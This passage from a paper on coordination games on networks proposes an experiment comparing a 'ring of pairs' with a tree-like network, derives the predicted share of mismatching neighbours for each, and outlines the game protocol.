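In Centola and Baronchelli's ring of 24 players, no player is more than six steps from another. Each player met only one neighbour per round, which slowed the spread of information, but 25 rounds were probably still enough for it to travel all the way round. By then, players could in theory have matched perfectly. The remaining mismatches reflect how people chose names and are weak evidence about what the network made possible.

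The shape of a network also makes less difference when the network is small. On a random network of 24 people with four neighbours each, up to 17 people are within two steps of any player, including the player. A leader can reach most of the population almost at once, so the expected disadvantage compared with a ring is unlikely to appear.

### A direct test

A direct test needs two networks that differ in how well they split into groups but have the same number of ties per person. The first can be a ring of pairs, in which two rings of 60 people lie side by side and each person is tied to the one opposite. All 120 people then have three neighbours, whereas a plain ring would give them only two. The comparison network also has 120 people with three neighbours each, but no loop of fewer than eight ties. Neither network has triangles, so clustering is zero in both.

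With a message radius of 3, a community on the ring of pairs can consist of five adjacent pairs. Someone in the middle pair reaches all ten members, and each break between communities cuts two ties. Since there are 15 ties per community, the predicted inefficiency with leaders is 2/15, or 0.13.

On the tree-like network, the limits already given for three neighbours and r = 3 apply, so the inefficiency is at least 0.36 with leaders and at least 0.18 under any protocol. These limits hold exactly at this size because the network has no short loops.

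The argument for the plain ring also gives a lower bound on inefficiency in the ring of pairs. Two people on opposite sides and six pairs apart are seven steps apart, so they act independently. The path between them has six ties along one side and one tie across. If R is the average inefficiency of ties along the sides and U that of ties across, then 6R + U ≥ 1. The overall inefficiency, (2R + U)/3, is therefore at least 1/9.

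| Predicted inefficiency (share of neighbours who mismatch) | Ring of pairs | Tree-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned leaders | 0.13 (6.7%) | at least 0.36 (18%) |
| Any protocol | at least 0.11 (5.6%) | at least 0.18 (9.2%) |
| Independent coin flips | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |

People on the tree-like network should therefore match less often than people on the ring of pairs, even though their messages reach 21 others rather than 11.

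In each round, players would exchange private messages over up to three steps, then choose once between two symbols. They would earn a fixed amount for each neighbour they match. The software would shuffle the symbols separately for each player, as Judd and colleagues did, and translate them in messages. Players would get new positions and new symbols every round so that they could not rely on precedent.

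With assigned leaders, the experiment would also test whether people follow a leader when most of their neighbours belong to other communities. On the tree-like network, a person at the edge of a community typically has one neighbour inside it and two outside. Chance would not much obscure the difference between the two predictions. On the ring of pairs, they differ by at least 11 percentage points, while the share of mismatches in a single round would have a standard deviation of about 2 points if everyone followed their leader.

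Other groups could play without assigned leaders or communities. If they did as badly on the ring of pairs as on the tree-like network, the likely reason would be trouble agreeing on borders and leaders, since the ring of pairs allows much better matching. An average clearly below the minimum that any protocol can achieve would point to a flaw in the design, such as a signal that everyone could see.
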